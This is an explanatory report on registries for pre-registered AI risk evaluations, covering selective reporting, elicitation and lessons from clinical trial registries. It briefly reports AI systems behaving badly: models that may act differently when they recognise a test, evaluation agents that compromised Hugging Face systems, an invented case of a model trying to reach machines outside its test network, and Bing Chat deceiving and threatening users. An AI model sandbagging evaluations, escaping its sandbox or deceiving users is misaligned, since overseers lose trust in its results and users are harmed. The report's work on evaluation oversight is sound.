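# Registries for pre-registered AI risk evaluations: design, enforcement and the danger of empty compliance

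## What it means to register an AI risk evaluation in advance

An evaluation registry is a shared, dated record of plans for testing AI models for dangers, and of the results of those tests. A developer or outside tester would file the plan before knowing how the model performs and add the results afterwards. Outsiders could then see which tests were run, which were made public and whether the testers followed their plans. Clinical trials have had such registries for more than two decades. As of December 2026, no such registry appears to bind AI developers. Most of what the public knows about a model's tests comes instead from its system card, a document reporting the tests and safeguards at release, which the developer writes after seeing the results.

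### Risk evaluations and the people who run them

A risk evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous ability, behaves unsafely or has safeguards that work. The cheapest form is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes one design that AISI uses heavily, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system and software checks whether it did. Automated tests like this take a few days to run. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone, because they do not resemble the way people use a model.

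In red-teaming, experts in a field such as virology or computer security work directly with the model and try to get something dangerous out of it. They may follow a scenario with set steps or start with only a goal (AISI's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. In the least structured version, described by a guest on a Lawfare podcast, an evaluator gives an expert a system and sees what they can do in ten hours. The work is slow and expensive, and AISI's teams usually try each scenario only once. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore cites advice to run benchmarks first and bring in the red team if the scores look worrying. AISI follows a similar order but still considers it an open question how far a cheap test can stand in for an expensive one.

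An uplift study measures how much difference a model makes to what people can do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The main outcome was how many in each group completed three core tasks that together model the making of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

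Developers run most of these tests on their own models. Government institutes such as AISI and independent organisations run others. One independent organisation, METR, assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Outside testers depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff of four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", but many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

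### How a result bears on release

A threshold is the result at which a developer has said that a risk requires action. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

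The Critical rule became relevant in 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed that after internal evaluations of a coming model, Astra, it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, after more evaluations, it had concluded that Astra met the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. It released the model two days later, with the added safeguards listed in its *Safety overview* (2026).

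So results do affect decisions, but getting from a score to a decision takes a good deal of judgement. One of OpenAI's two conditions for the Critical level is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", and no particular number of solved tasks amounts to that. The company combined benchmarks with expert assessments to reach a judgement. Anthropic also used judgement in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. AISI's long-term aim is to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and define in advance which results would count as above it. A registry is an obvious place to record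 those definitions, since a developer who decides what a score means after seeing it can choose the interpretation that suits it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous, because a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. A failed test is reassuring only if the testers put enough work into elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort used to bring out the most a model can do. AISI's methods include rewriting prompts, giving the model extra training on the subject, breaking its safeguards and building software around it, but AISI says it is still far from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a determined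 user might. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends reading results as lower bounds. The final score doesn't show how much elicitation was done, so a reader can't tell from it how far the model's real ability might exceed the result.

### Fixing the plan first

Pre-registering a study means filing a dated plan of what it will measure and how the results will be analysed, before anyone knows those results. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) defines pre-registration as "committing to analytic steps without advance knowledge of the research outcomes". *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* adds that the plan must go into a repository where others can find it, and that the researchers must report every analysis they planned. The plan normally names a primary outcome, the one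 measure that will decide the study's main question.

One reason for this is statistical. Researchers commonly treat a result as evidence if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Nosek and colleagues point out that the interpretation of such a result depends on whether it came from the only test or from one of 20. With 20 independent tests and no real effect to find, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the one striking result cannot correct for the other tests. The other reason is that people who know how a study came out tend to believe they expected it, and researchers can misremember their original question without intending to deceive.

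Researchers in most sciences are tempted to find an effect, but a developer testing its own model usually has an interest in finding that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. A test can easily produce that result by accident if it uses too few attempts per task, weak tools or too few participants. A plan that fixes the statistics but not the elicitation therefore leaves the more likely source of error uncontrolled.

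AISI already practises what it calls "preregistration". Its staff design, review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model. The plan includes guidelines for elicitation but not the final prompts and settings, because nobody can know these until they have tried the model. AISI says it does this to give the team clarity, reduce work under deadline and leave time for quality checks. A registry would also let outsiders compare the final report with the plan, which AISI does not list among its reasons.

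Academic journals offer a stricter version, the Registered Report, described in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022). Researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before doing the research. Reviewers criticise the plan, and if the journal accepts it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the outcome. After the study, reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether their conclusions fit the results. Ordinary registration puts a date on a plan without anyone reviewing its quality.

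### Testing a claim and looking around

Researchers do confirmatory work when they test a claim they stated beforehand, and exploratory work when they look for what nobody expected. Pre-registration allows both and labels them. As Nosek and colleagues write, "its purpose is to make clear which is which".

The laboratory trial shows why it matters whether an analysis was planned in advance. Hong and colleagues filed their plan before the participants started, and a detailed analysis plan later, while the analysts still did not know who had used AI. The primary outcome showed no benefit from AI. But among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant gap. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the benefit of AI at roughly 1.4-fold, though with a range that included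 no benefit. The trial could therefore have been reported as showing either a benefit or none. Because the plan had named the primary outcome, readers know which result answers the main question, and Hong and colleagues label the pooled estimate as an analysis they devised afterwards. Registration did not fix the study's biggest weakness, which was that it could easily have missed a real effect, because success rates were much lower than the 19% and 40% or so that the team had planned for.

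In safety work, exploratory findings can be more alarming than planned ones. OpenAI tested Astra on a benchmark that asks a model to exploit known software flaws, and Astra scored 100%. The company worried that the training data might have included the material, so it built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on those, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. A sensible rule would allow that finding in a report even though it was not in the plan. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that researchers can also register exploratory work, by fixing how they will process and analyse the data without predicting what they will find.

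A deviation is any difference between the registered plan and what the researchers did. Nosek and colleagues imagine a psychologist who plans to observe 100 infants but manages to recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep, which her plan has no rule for. If she records a change to the plan before seeing the outcomes, the change does little harm. If she records it afterward, the risk of bias is greater, but readers can still judge the change for themselves.

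### One evaluation from filing to publication

In the invented case that follows, an independent evaluator is about to test whether a developer's unreleased model can break into computer networks without human help. The order of steps broadly matches the protocol in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, where evaluators file an entry at the end of planning and complete it with a final report.

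1. The evaluator writes the plan. There are 40 tasks, each with a hidden flag, and the model gets ten attempts at each. The primary outcome is the share of tasks it solves at least once, and the developer has agreed that half or more reaches its threshold. Two engineers may spend two weeks improving the prompts and tools, using ten practice tasks that do not count towards the score.
2. On 2 March the evaluator files the plan. The registry issues a number and a date. Because the tasks would be worthless if they leaked, the entry is sealed: the public can see that it exists and when it arrived, but not what it contains.
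3. The developer opens access to the model a week later. The engineers do their two weeks of elicitation and then run the test.
4. Two tasks turn out to be broken, because the target machine never starts. Before anyone scores the runs, the evaluator adds a dated note to the entry that drops both tasks.
5. The model solves 19 of the remaining 38 tasks, exactly half, and so reaches the threshold. The evaluator deposits the result along with the figure for all 40 tasks, 47.5%, which would have fallen short. Under a separate heading, marked exploratory, the report describes three runs in which the model tried to reach machines outside the test network.
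6. The developer strengthens its safeguards, releases the model in May and cites the entry's number in the system card. The registry's operator unseals the parts of the plan that are safe to publish, and the evaluator files a new entry for a proper test of the behaviour seen in those three runs.

The outcome here depends on the note in step 4. Dropping two broken tasks is reasonable, but it puts the model over the threshold, and a developer unhappy with the result would have good reason to dispute it. The date on the note shows whether the evaluator made the choice before or after seeing the scores. Without a registry entry, the public would see only a percentage and would have to trust whoever published it.

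### Registries of other things

An evaluation registry differs from three similar public records. A model registry lists models, so Astra would have one entry, however many evaluators tested it and whatever they found. An incident database lists harms and near misses after the event. It would include the episode earlier in 2026 when agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A leaderboard lists scores, such as Astra's 100%. An evaluation registry would hold the plan behind that score, the reason for the second set of 20 flaws and the date OpenAI decided to build that set. It would also hold plans for tests whose results were never published, which a leaderboard cannot show when developers choose which scores to submit.

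## Evidence that AI evaluation results are reported selectively

Selective reporting means publishing only the studies, outcomes or analyses that suit the author. In medicine, it tends to make a treatment look better than it is. An AI developer that hopes to find no danger benefits from errors that hide a model's abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, and that current tests cannot show that a model lacks a given harmful ability.

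Ordinary statistical habits have the same effect. Researchers who hold false alarms to 5% conventionally accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect. That is sensible when the main worry is approving a useless drug, but in a test for danger, a miss is worse than a false alarm. Small tests often miss real dangers. If a model can carry out some attack in 5% of its attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Over a hundred attempts, the chance that it fails every time drops to 0.6%, and a criminal with a few weeks can easily make that many.

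### Choosing among test setups

Anyone who tests a model has to choose the prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule, and whether to switch off the model's safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a developer who reports only results obtained with safeguards on makes the model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody bypasses them. Many other choices are harder to criticise because several options are reasonable.

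Suppose a developer tests a model that has a dangerous ability, using five defensible setups that each have an independent 20% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one setup misses the ability is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the developer can report that one. If the developer had committed to a single setup in advance, the chance of false reassurance would have been 20%. The developer can raise it to 67% without faking anything, by deciding after seeing the results that the setup with the reassuring result was the soundest.

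A reader who saw all five results would, on average, see four that reveal the ability. The chance that none of them reveal it is about 1 in 3,000.

Real setups are rarely independent, though. The same engineers build them, often with the same tools, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may do so in every setup. Suppose a shared flaw makes all five setups miss the ability 10% of the time, and in the other 90% of cases each setup independently misses it one time in nine. Each setup alone still misses the ability 20% of the time.

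| How the setups fail | At least one misses the ability | All five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 67% | 0.03% |
| Partly through a shared flaw | 50% | 10% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% |

When test results are correlated, a developer has fewer distinct results to choose from, but repeated testing is also less reassuring. A registry that listed all five setups would solve the problem in the middle column but not the one in the right-hand column, where every test fails for the same reason and the developer could publish everything in good faith and still be wrong.

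### A leaderboard that let developers pick their scores

The clearest documented case of selective reporting concerns the general quality of chatbots, not their dangers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type in a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site had an unstated policy of letting a few favoured developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

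If the 27 variants tested were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would on average be about two standard errors above the true level. In practice some variants are better than others, and choosing the best one is harmless if the developer then releases it. But Singh and colleagues report that the site did not guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. They also found, through simulation and by entering private variants of their own, that picking the best score raises rankings.

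Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had a stake in the answer. They began investigating after noticing that visitors were seeing Cohere's model less often than its rivals'. Their main recommendation was that the site should publish every score, including those of private variants, and allow none to be retracted, which is one of the main features of a registry. Their data suggest the site needed a registry for other reasons too, since it had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models but officially listed 47 as retired.

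The method would work equally well on a danger test, where the developer would want the lowest score instead of the highest. That does not mean anyone has used it this way. McCaslin and colleagues mention the leaderboard case and say only that similar concerns might arise in safety testing in future.

### How far a scoring rule can move a safety result

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much a safety test's result depends on how the test is run. Six leading models answered the same questions directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that makes a model work in several steps or check its own answers). The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). The main study included 60,112 scored answers. Before collecting the data, Gringras registered the hypotheses,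 statistical model and scoring rules on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The plan also listed 29 analytic choices that a researcher could make in more than one way.

The format of the question mattered more than most of the scaffolds. In a side experiment, five of the models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. When they used their own words, the models resisted the user's opinion 19.6 percentage points more often on the sycophancy questions, and their safety score on bias was 4.8 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first on sycophancy in multiple choice, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus came first in open-ended form, with 75.0% against 60.0%. Either company could have published an accurate result in which its own model won. Part of the gap may come from the grading, since software read off the multiple-choice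 answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones, but a reader who saw only one score still wouldn't know that the other format gave a different result.

Gringras also compared the registered method of scoring refusals, which used an AI model as the judge, with a cheaper method that searches for words and phrases typical of a refusal. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. On one measure of the Chinese model DeepSeek, for example, the keyword score fell by 14.2 points while the judge's score rose by 3.6. On a measure of how often information leaked during multi-step work, the keyword method gave 39.3% and the judge 4.4%.

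An earlier version of the paper had used the keyword method, contrary to its own registration. The revised version of October 2026 returns to the registered judge and acknowledges the departure. Registration didn't stop the researcher from switching scorers, but it gave readers a fixed document to compare the paper with. The revised paper also lists other departures. The registered plan was to test between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations of analytic choices, but the main analysis varied three choices, in 18 combinations, and an exploratory analysis varied nine, in 384. The figure of 29 is therefore the number of choices that were open, and Gringras tested only some of them.

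A scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a question into parts that the model answers separately, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. The drop appeared in all 18 combinations of the main analysis. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first had a much less stable effect. The main analysis showed a fall of 0.8 points, but about three-quarters of the exploratory combinations showed a statistically significant improvement. Anyone free to choose one combination could have reported either that critics make models safer or that they make them slightly less safe.

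The study did not test for dangerous abilities such as weapons knowledge or hacking, and nobody knows whether tests of those abilities are equally sensitive to format. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, also did most of the work of building the test software, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built by a different model. Still, the study used simple, familiar benchmarks. Long, open-ended tests of hacking or laboratory skill involve more decisions, so they probably leave testers at least as much freedom. Gringras describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

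### What published results leave out

Readers can correct for a favourable choice only if the report discloses it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers public test results into one database and flags missing information. The database held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The researchers checked whether each result came with the few settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these were the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of the model as an agent, they also looked for details such as the test plan and the limits on the model's effort.

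At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The plan and the limits were missing for every agent test, and without them a reader of a dangerous-capability test cannot judge how well the model's capabilities were elicited. For 180 pairings of model and benchmark reported by both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. A field for a link to a pre-registration was empty for every benchmark.

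Independent checking was also rare. For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had published the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% margin in 94 of 181 cases. That margin does not account for chance variation, and across all the pairings with more than one kind of source, the share exceeding it was only 7.2%. The figures do show that a second measurement sometimes disagrees with the first.

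Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks but just 0.8% on safety benchmarks, which goes against the idea that they control the evidence on safety. This is good news about tests that anyone can download and run. It is probably weak evidence about the private biology and hacking tests behind release decisions, since the database draws on public leaderboards, common testing software and volunteers' contributions. An empty field is also hard to interpret, because the tester may have withheld the setting or never recorded it.

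The reports that developers publish with their models deal more directly with danger. McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a standard checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other, cover matters such as the number of questions, how the testers got the best performance out of the model, how human experts scored and what the developer concluded. Developers should also state which scores would indicate a dangerous ability and whether they fixed those scores before running the test. The checklist measures only how well developers report their tests, so a badly designed test can pass if the report describes it fully.

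Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases two of them graded each test separately. They then settled disagreements together and invited the companies to object. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said what results would have led the company to a different conclusion.

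Individual tests were documented less fully than those totals suggest, because each company left out different details from different tests. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met five of the 19 criteria that applied to it. The best for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for o3 met 11 of 20, again counting criteria that were only partly met.

Reed and colleagues give an example of how an omission can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it had become worrying. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

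The other example is a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had hidden this improvement, perhaps because both models had already reached the highest score it could usefully measure. OpenAI's report stated which format it used, and SecureBio did not publish its recommendation of the harder one until later, so the example is not evidence of an attempt to mislead. It shows that a defensible setup can make a model look less capable than another setup would.

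Three reports from early 2025 cannot represent the whole industry at the end of 2026. Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was getting more detailed, but they picked companies that were already among the most open. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or one with too little information to grade.

### Omission, and what nobody has shown

None of this research found a developer hiding a dangerous result. Most of it could not have, because the researchers graded and counted only published information. If a company ran a test and never mentioned it, the omission would not show up as a blank field in a database or an unmet criterion in a model report. To find such a test, an outsider would need a list of the tests that developers had started.

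Developers may also have innocent reasons for much of what they leave out. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may omit details of elicitation because these could help attackers or competitors, or because they did not realise that readers wanted them. Academics, who have no product to protect, leave out the same things. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic evaluations of language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. The evaluations usually tested models well behind the best available at the time, with a median gap of about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text could be checked, only 21.2% stated whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor say they are not alleging bad faith. Because weak elicitation and thin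 reporting are evidently common without bad faith, they are poor evidence that a company is deliberately concealing something.

Outside evaluators could in principle report what a company would prefer to leave out, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that they often get limited use of the model, limited information about it and little time, all of which can weaken a test. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern that the findings could reveal trade secrets. That concern may well be sincere, but a company could use the same control to hold back an embarrassing finding, and outsiders would be unable to tell which reason was behind it.

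Companies in other industries have done worse than omit details. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. These cases show that large companies sometimes suppress safety evidence when they control it and stand to lose from it. AI developers are in that position, though the cases don't show that any of them has behaved in the same way.

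Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that regulation should first aim to bring out evidence, through transparency and documentation rules that do not require prior proof of danger. They are answering politicians, investors and academics who want strong evidence of harm before governments commit to strict rules. They object that much of the evidence comes from the companies the rules would bind, which choose what to disclose and have a reason not to produce proof if governments wait for it.

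Casper and colleagues' main example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes deceived or threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind it. Casper and colleagues argue that such a report would have helped other researchers but would not have served Microsoft's public relations. They add that the industry also shapes independent research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. In a study they cite, a large majority of the computer science academics had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

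This argument rests on incentives and examples, and it doesn't measure how much evidence is missing. The incentives are still real, and evidence can go missing without a conspiracy if each company publishes what suits it. An evaluation registry would solve only part of the problem. It would not have captured Bing Chat's behaviour, which came to light when the public used the product, and it cannot list a test that no one chose to run. Casper and colleagues also worry about tests that are never run, since researchers tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure.

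## How medical trial registries work and what they changed

Most proposals for an AI evaluation registry are modelled on clinical trial registries. A trial registry is a public database where researchers describe a trial before it starts. In some registries, they also report the results afterwards. The largest is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine has run since 2000.

### How registration became a condition of publication

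Doctors asked for trial registries long before anyone had to use one. In 1986 the cancer researcher John Simes compared published trials of drugs for advanced ovarian cancer with trials listed in a registry. The published trials suggested that a combination of drugs prolonged survival, while the registered ones showed no clear benefit. Simes proposed an international registry. In 1997 the US Congress ordered a national registry for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, but researchers were slow to use it after it opened.

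A case over paroxetine, an antidepressant made by GlaxoSmithKline, changed this. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company, accusing it of withholding trials in children and teenagers that cast doubt on the drug's benefits and safety. The company denied wrongdoing, but settled two months later for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials. Researchers who later reanalysed the raw data from one trial found that paroxetine had done no better than a placebo on any outcome specified in advance, and that it could lead to self-injury and suicidal behaviour. Regulators also held unpublished trials of similar drugs. *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression* describes a review that used data from six unpublished studies, obtained through the British medicines regulator.

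In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members would no longer publish unregistered trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers had to register a trial before the first participant joined if recruitment began on or after 1 July 2005. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

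Many researchers and companies feared that registration would be a burden and stifle competition, as the journal editors recalled in a statement carried in BioSpace's *Clinical Trial Registration*, but they registered anyway. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the registration rate rose by 73% within five months in 2005. The editors had no legal power, but they could refuse to publish unregistered trials. Sales representatives cite journal articles when they promote drugs to doctors, so a trial that no good journal would publish was worth less to the company that had paid for it. Journal editors have no similar control over AI system cards, because developers publish these themselves.

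A 2007 US law required researchers to register many trials of drugs and medical devices and to post results. A federal rule that took effect in 2017 specified which trials the law covered, extended the duty to post results to trials of unapproved products, and required researchers to submit the full protocol and statistical analysis plan with the results.

### A trial's record from first entry to posted results

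The World Health Organization's minimum data set for registering a trial has 24 items. Some identify the trial, its sponsor, its funders and the people to contact. Others give the disease, the treatments, the rules on who may take part, the planned number of participants and the date the first one joins. Researchers must also name the primary outcomes and the most important secondary ones, and say when they will measure them. The remaining items include ethics approval, completion, results and plans for sharing participants' data.

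The registry gives each trial a number, which researchers are supposed to cite in every later article about it. Anyone can search for that number to find out whether a finished trial led to a publication.

The journals require registration by the time the first participant joins, while US law allows another 21 days. The editors are strict because of what they think registration is for. *Prespecification, Trial Fidelity, and the Causal Interpretation of RCT Results* (Lewis, 2026), a talk by the senior statistical editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, quotes their list of purposes: preventing selective publication and reporting, avoiding duplicated research, telling patients about trials they might join, and showing ethics boards what similar work exists. The editors say that registering a trial when the article is ready to submit "meets none of these purposes".

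Researchers can change a trial's entry at any time, and often do. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) explains that the main page on ClinicalTrials.gov shows only the latest version. Every earlier version is a few clicks away, but a reader who doesn't look for the first one could easily mistake the current text for the original plan.

Many changes are legitimate. Lewis lists new evidence from outside the trial, changes in funding or priorities, and advice from the trial's monitoring board. The board can look at the results while the trial is running, but a "firewall" keeps that knowledge from the people who decide on the design. Lewis worries about changes made by someone who already knows how the treatment groups differ. The registry shows when a change was made, but not what the person who made it knew.

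Under US law, researchers must post results within a year of collecting the last data on a primary outcome, although by April 2023 the authorities had collected no fines for missed deadlines. The results go into set fields: how many people entered and left each group, the groups' characteristics at the start, the figures for each primary and secondary outcome, and any harmful events. Missing information is easier to spot in these fields than in an article, where the authors decide what to mention.

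Decker and Ottaviani note that ClinicalTrials.gov does not require a complete analysis plan at registration and that researchers rarely provide one. A researcher may, for example, name the outcome in advance without saying how the analysis will handle people who drop out, and that choice can decide whether a result is statistically significant.

### Whether the results changed

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones had.

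Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, about half of these later trials would have looked successful, much like the earlier ones.

They considered several other explanations. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using a placebo was almost the same in both periods (60% and 64%). Industry funding was common in the later period, but it would be expected to produce more positive results. Missing publications cannot easily explain the change, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. The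 institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The trials also differed in what they measured. In ten of the 17 earlier successes, the primary outcome was something like blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which is usually easier to change than the risk of death. This difference explains only part of the gap. Among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack, roughly seven of 14 succeeded in the earlier period and one of 21 in the later one.

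A more serious problem is that every trial in the later group was registered and none in the earlier group was, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials started before the registry opened in 2000, so their researchers can only have registered them partway through. Doing so may still have committed the researchers to an outcome before they saw the results. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show cause and effect.

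Researchers who compared registered and unregistered trials from the same period found much smaller differences. In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) examined 1,122 randomised trials published in December 2012. The main finding was positive in 52.1% of registered trials and 60.9% of unregistered trials. After adjusting for size, funding and other features, they estimated that registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive, and concluded that there was little evidence of a difference. Dechartres and colleagues compared 165 trials within reviews of the same treatments. Treatments tended to look better in trials registered late or not at all, but the difference was not statistically significant.

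Studies of narrower groups of trials disagree on whether registered trials are less likely to have favourable findings. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable findings in 31 of 35 unregistered trials and 251 of 390 registered ones. But in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, which covers new cancer drugs, registered trials were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. These comparisons are weak evidence either way, because careful researchers are probably more likely both to register a trial and to run it well.

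Decker and Ottaviani tried to get round this by looking for traces of selective reporting in the results themselves. If researchers report honestly, about as many results should fall just past the 5% line for statistical significance as just short of it. They examined 10,120 results on primary outcomes from 4,810 drug trials. Among trials registered after they had started, results were about 54% more concentrated just past the line than just short of it. Among trials registered in time, there was no significant jump. The difference remained when they compared trials by the same sponsor, so it is less likely to reflect some sponsors being more honest than others. However, fewer than one in ten eligible trials had posted a result precise enough to include. Decker and Ottaviani also cite a 2015 study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys, who found no sign that the journals' rule had reduced publication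 bias.

Registration seems to have helped most where a sponsor had money at stake. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other with different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked about 49% more effective when its maker paid for the trial, mostly because companies left unfavourable trials unpublished. The advantage shrank significantly after 2005, but Oostrom warns that attitudes to openness were changing at the same time and that the 2007 law soon added further pressure.

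Turner and colleagues could measure concealment directly, because a company seeking approval must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its main trials, including the failures. They compared the FDA's files with the published articles. For 12 older antidepressants, companies had openly reported only four of the 37 trials that the FDA did not consider positive. For four newer ones, approved between 2008 and 2013, they had openly reported seven of 15 such trials. Of the other eight, six were never published. The company behind the other two combined them in one article that opened with a favourable pooled result and did not give the separate, unfavourable results until the fifth page of the results section. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but say that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway.

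Registration has probably made it harder to hide bad results, but its effect on trial results overall is likely far smaller than the heart trials suggest. Registration also gave outsiders a list of trials to check. Oostrom could find results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010.

### What happened to trials of medical AI

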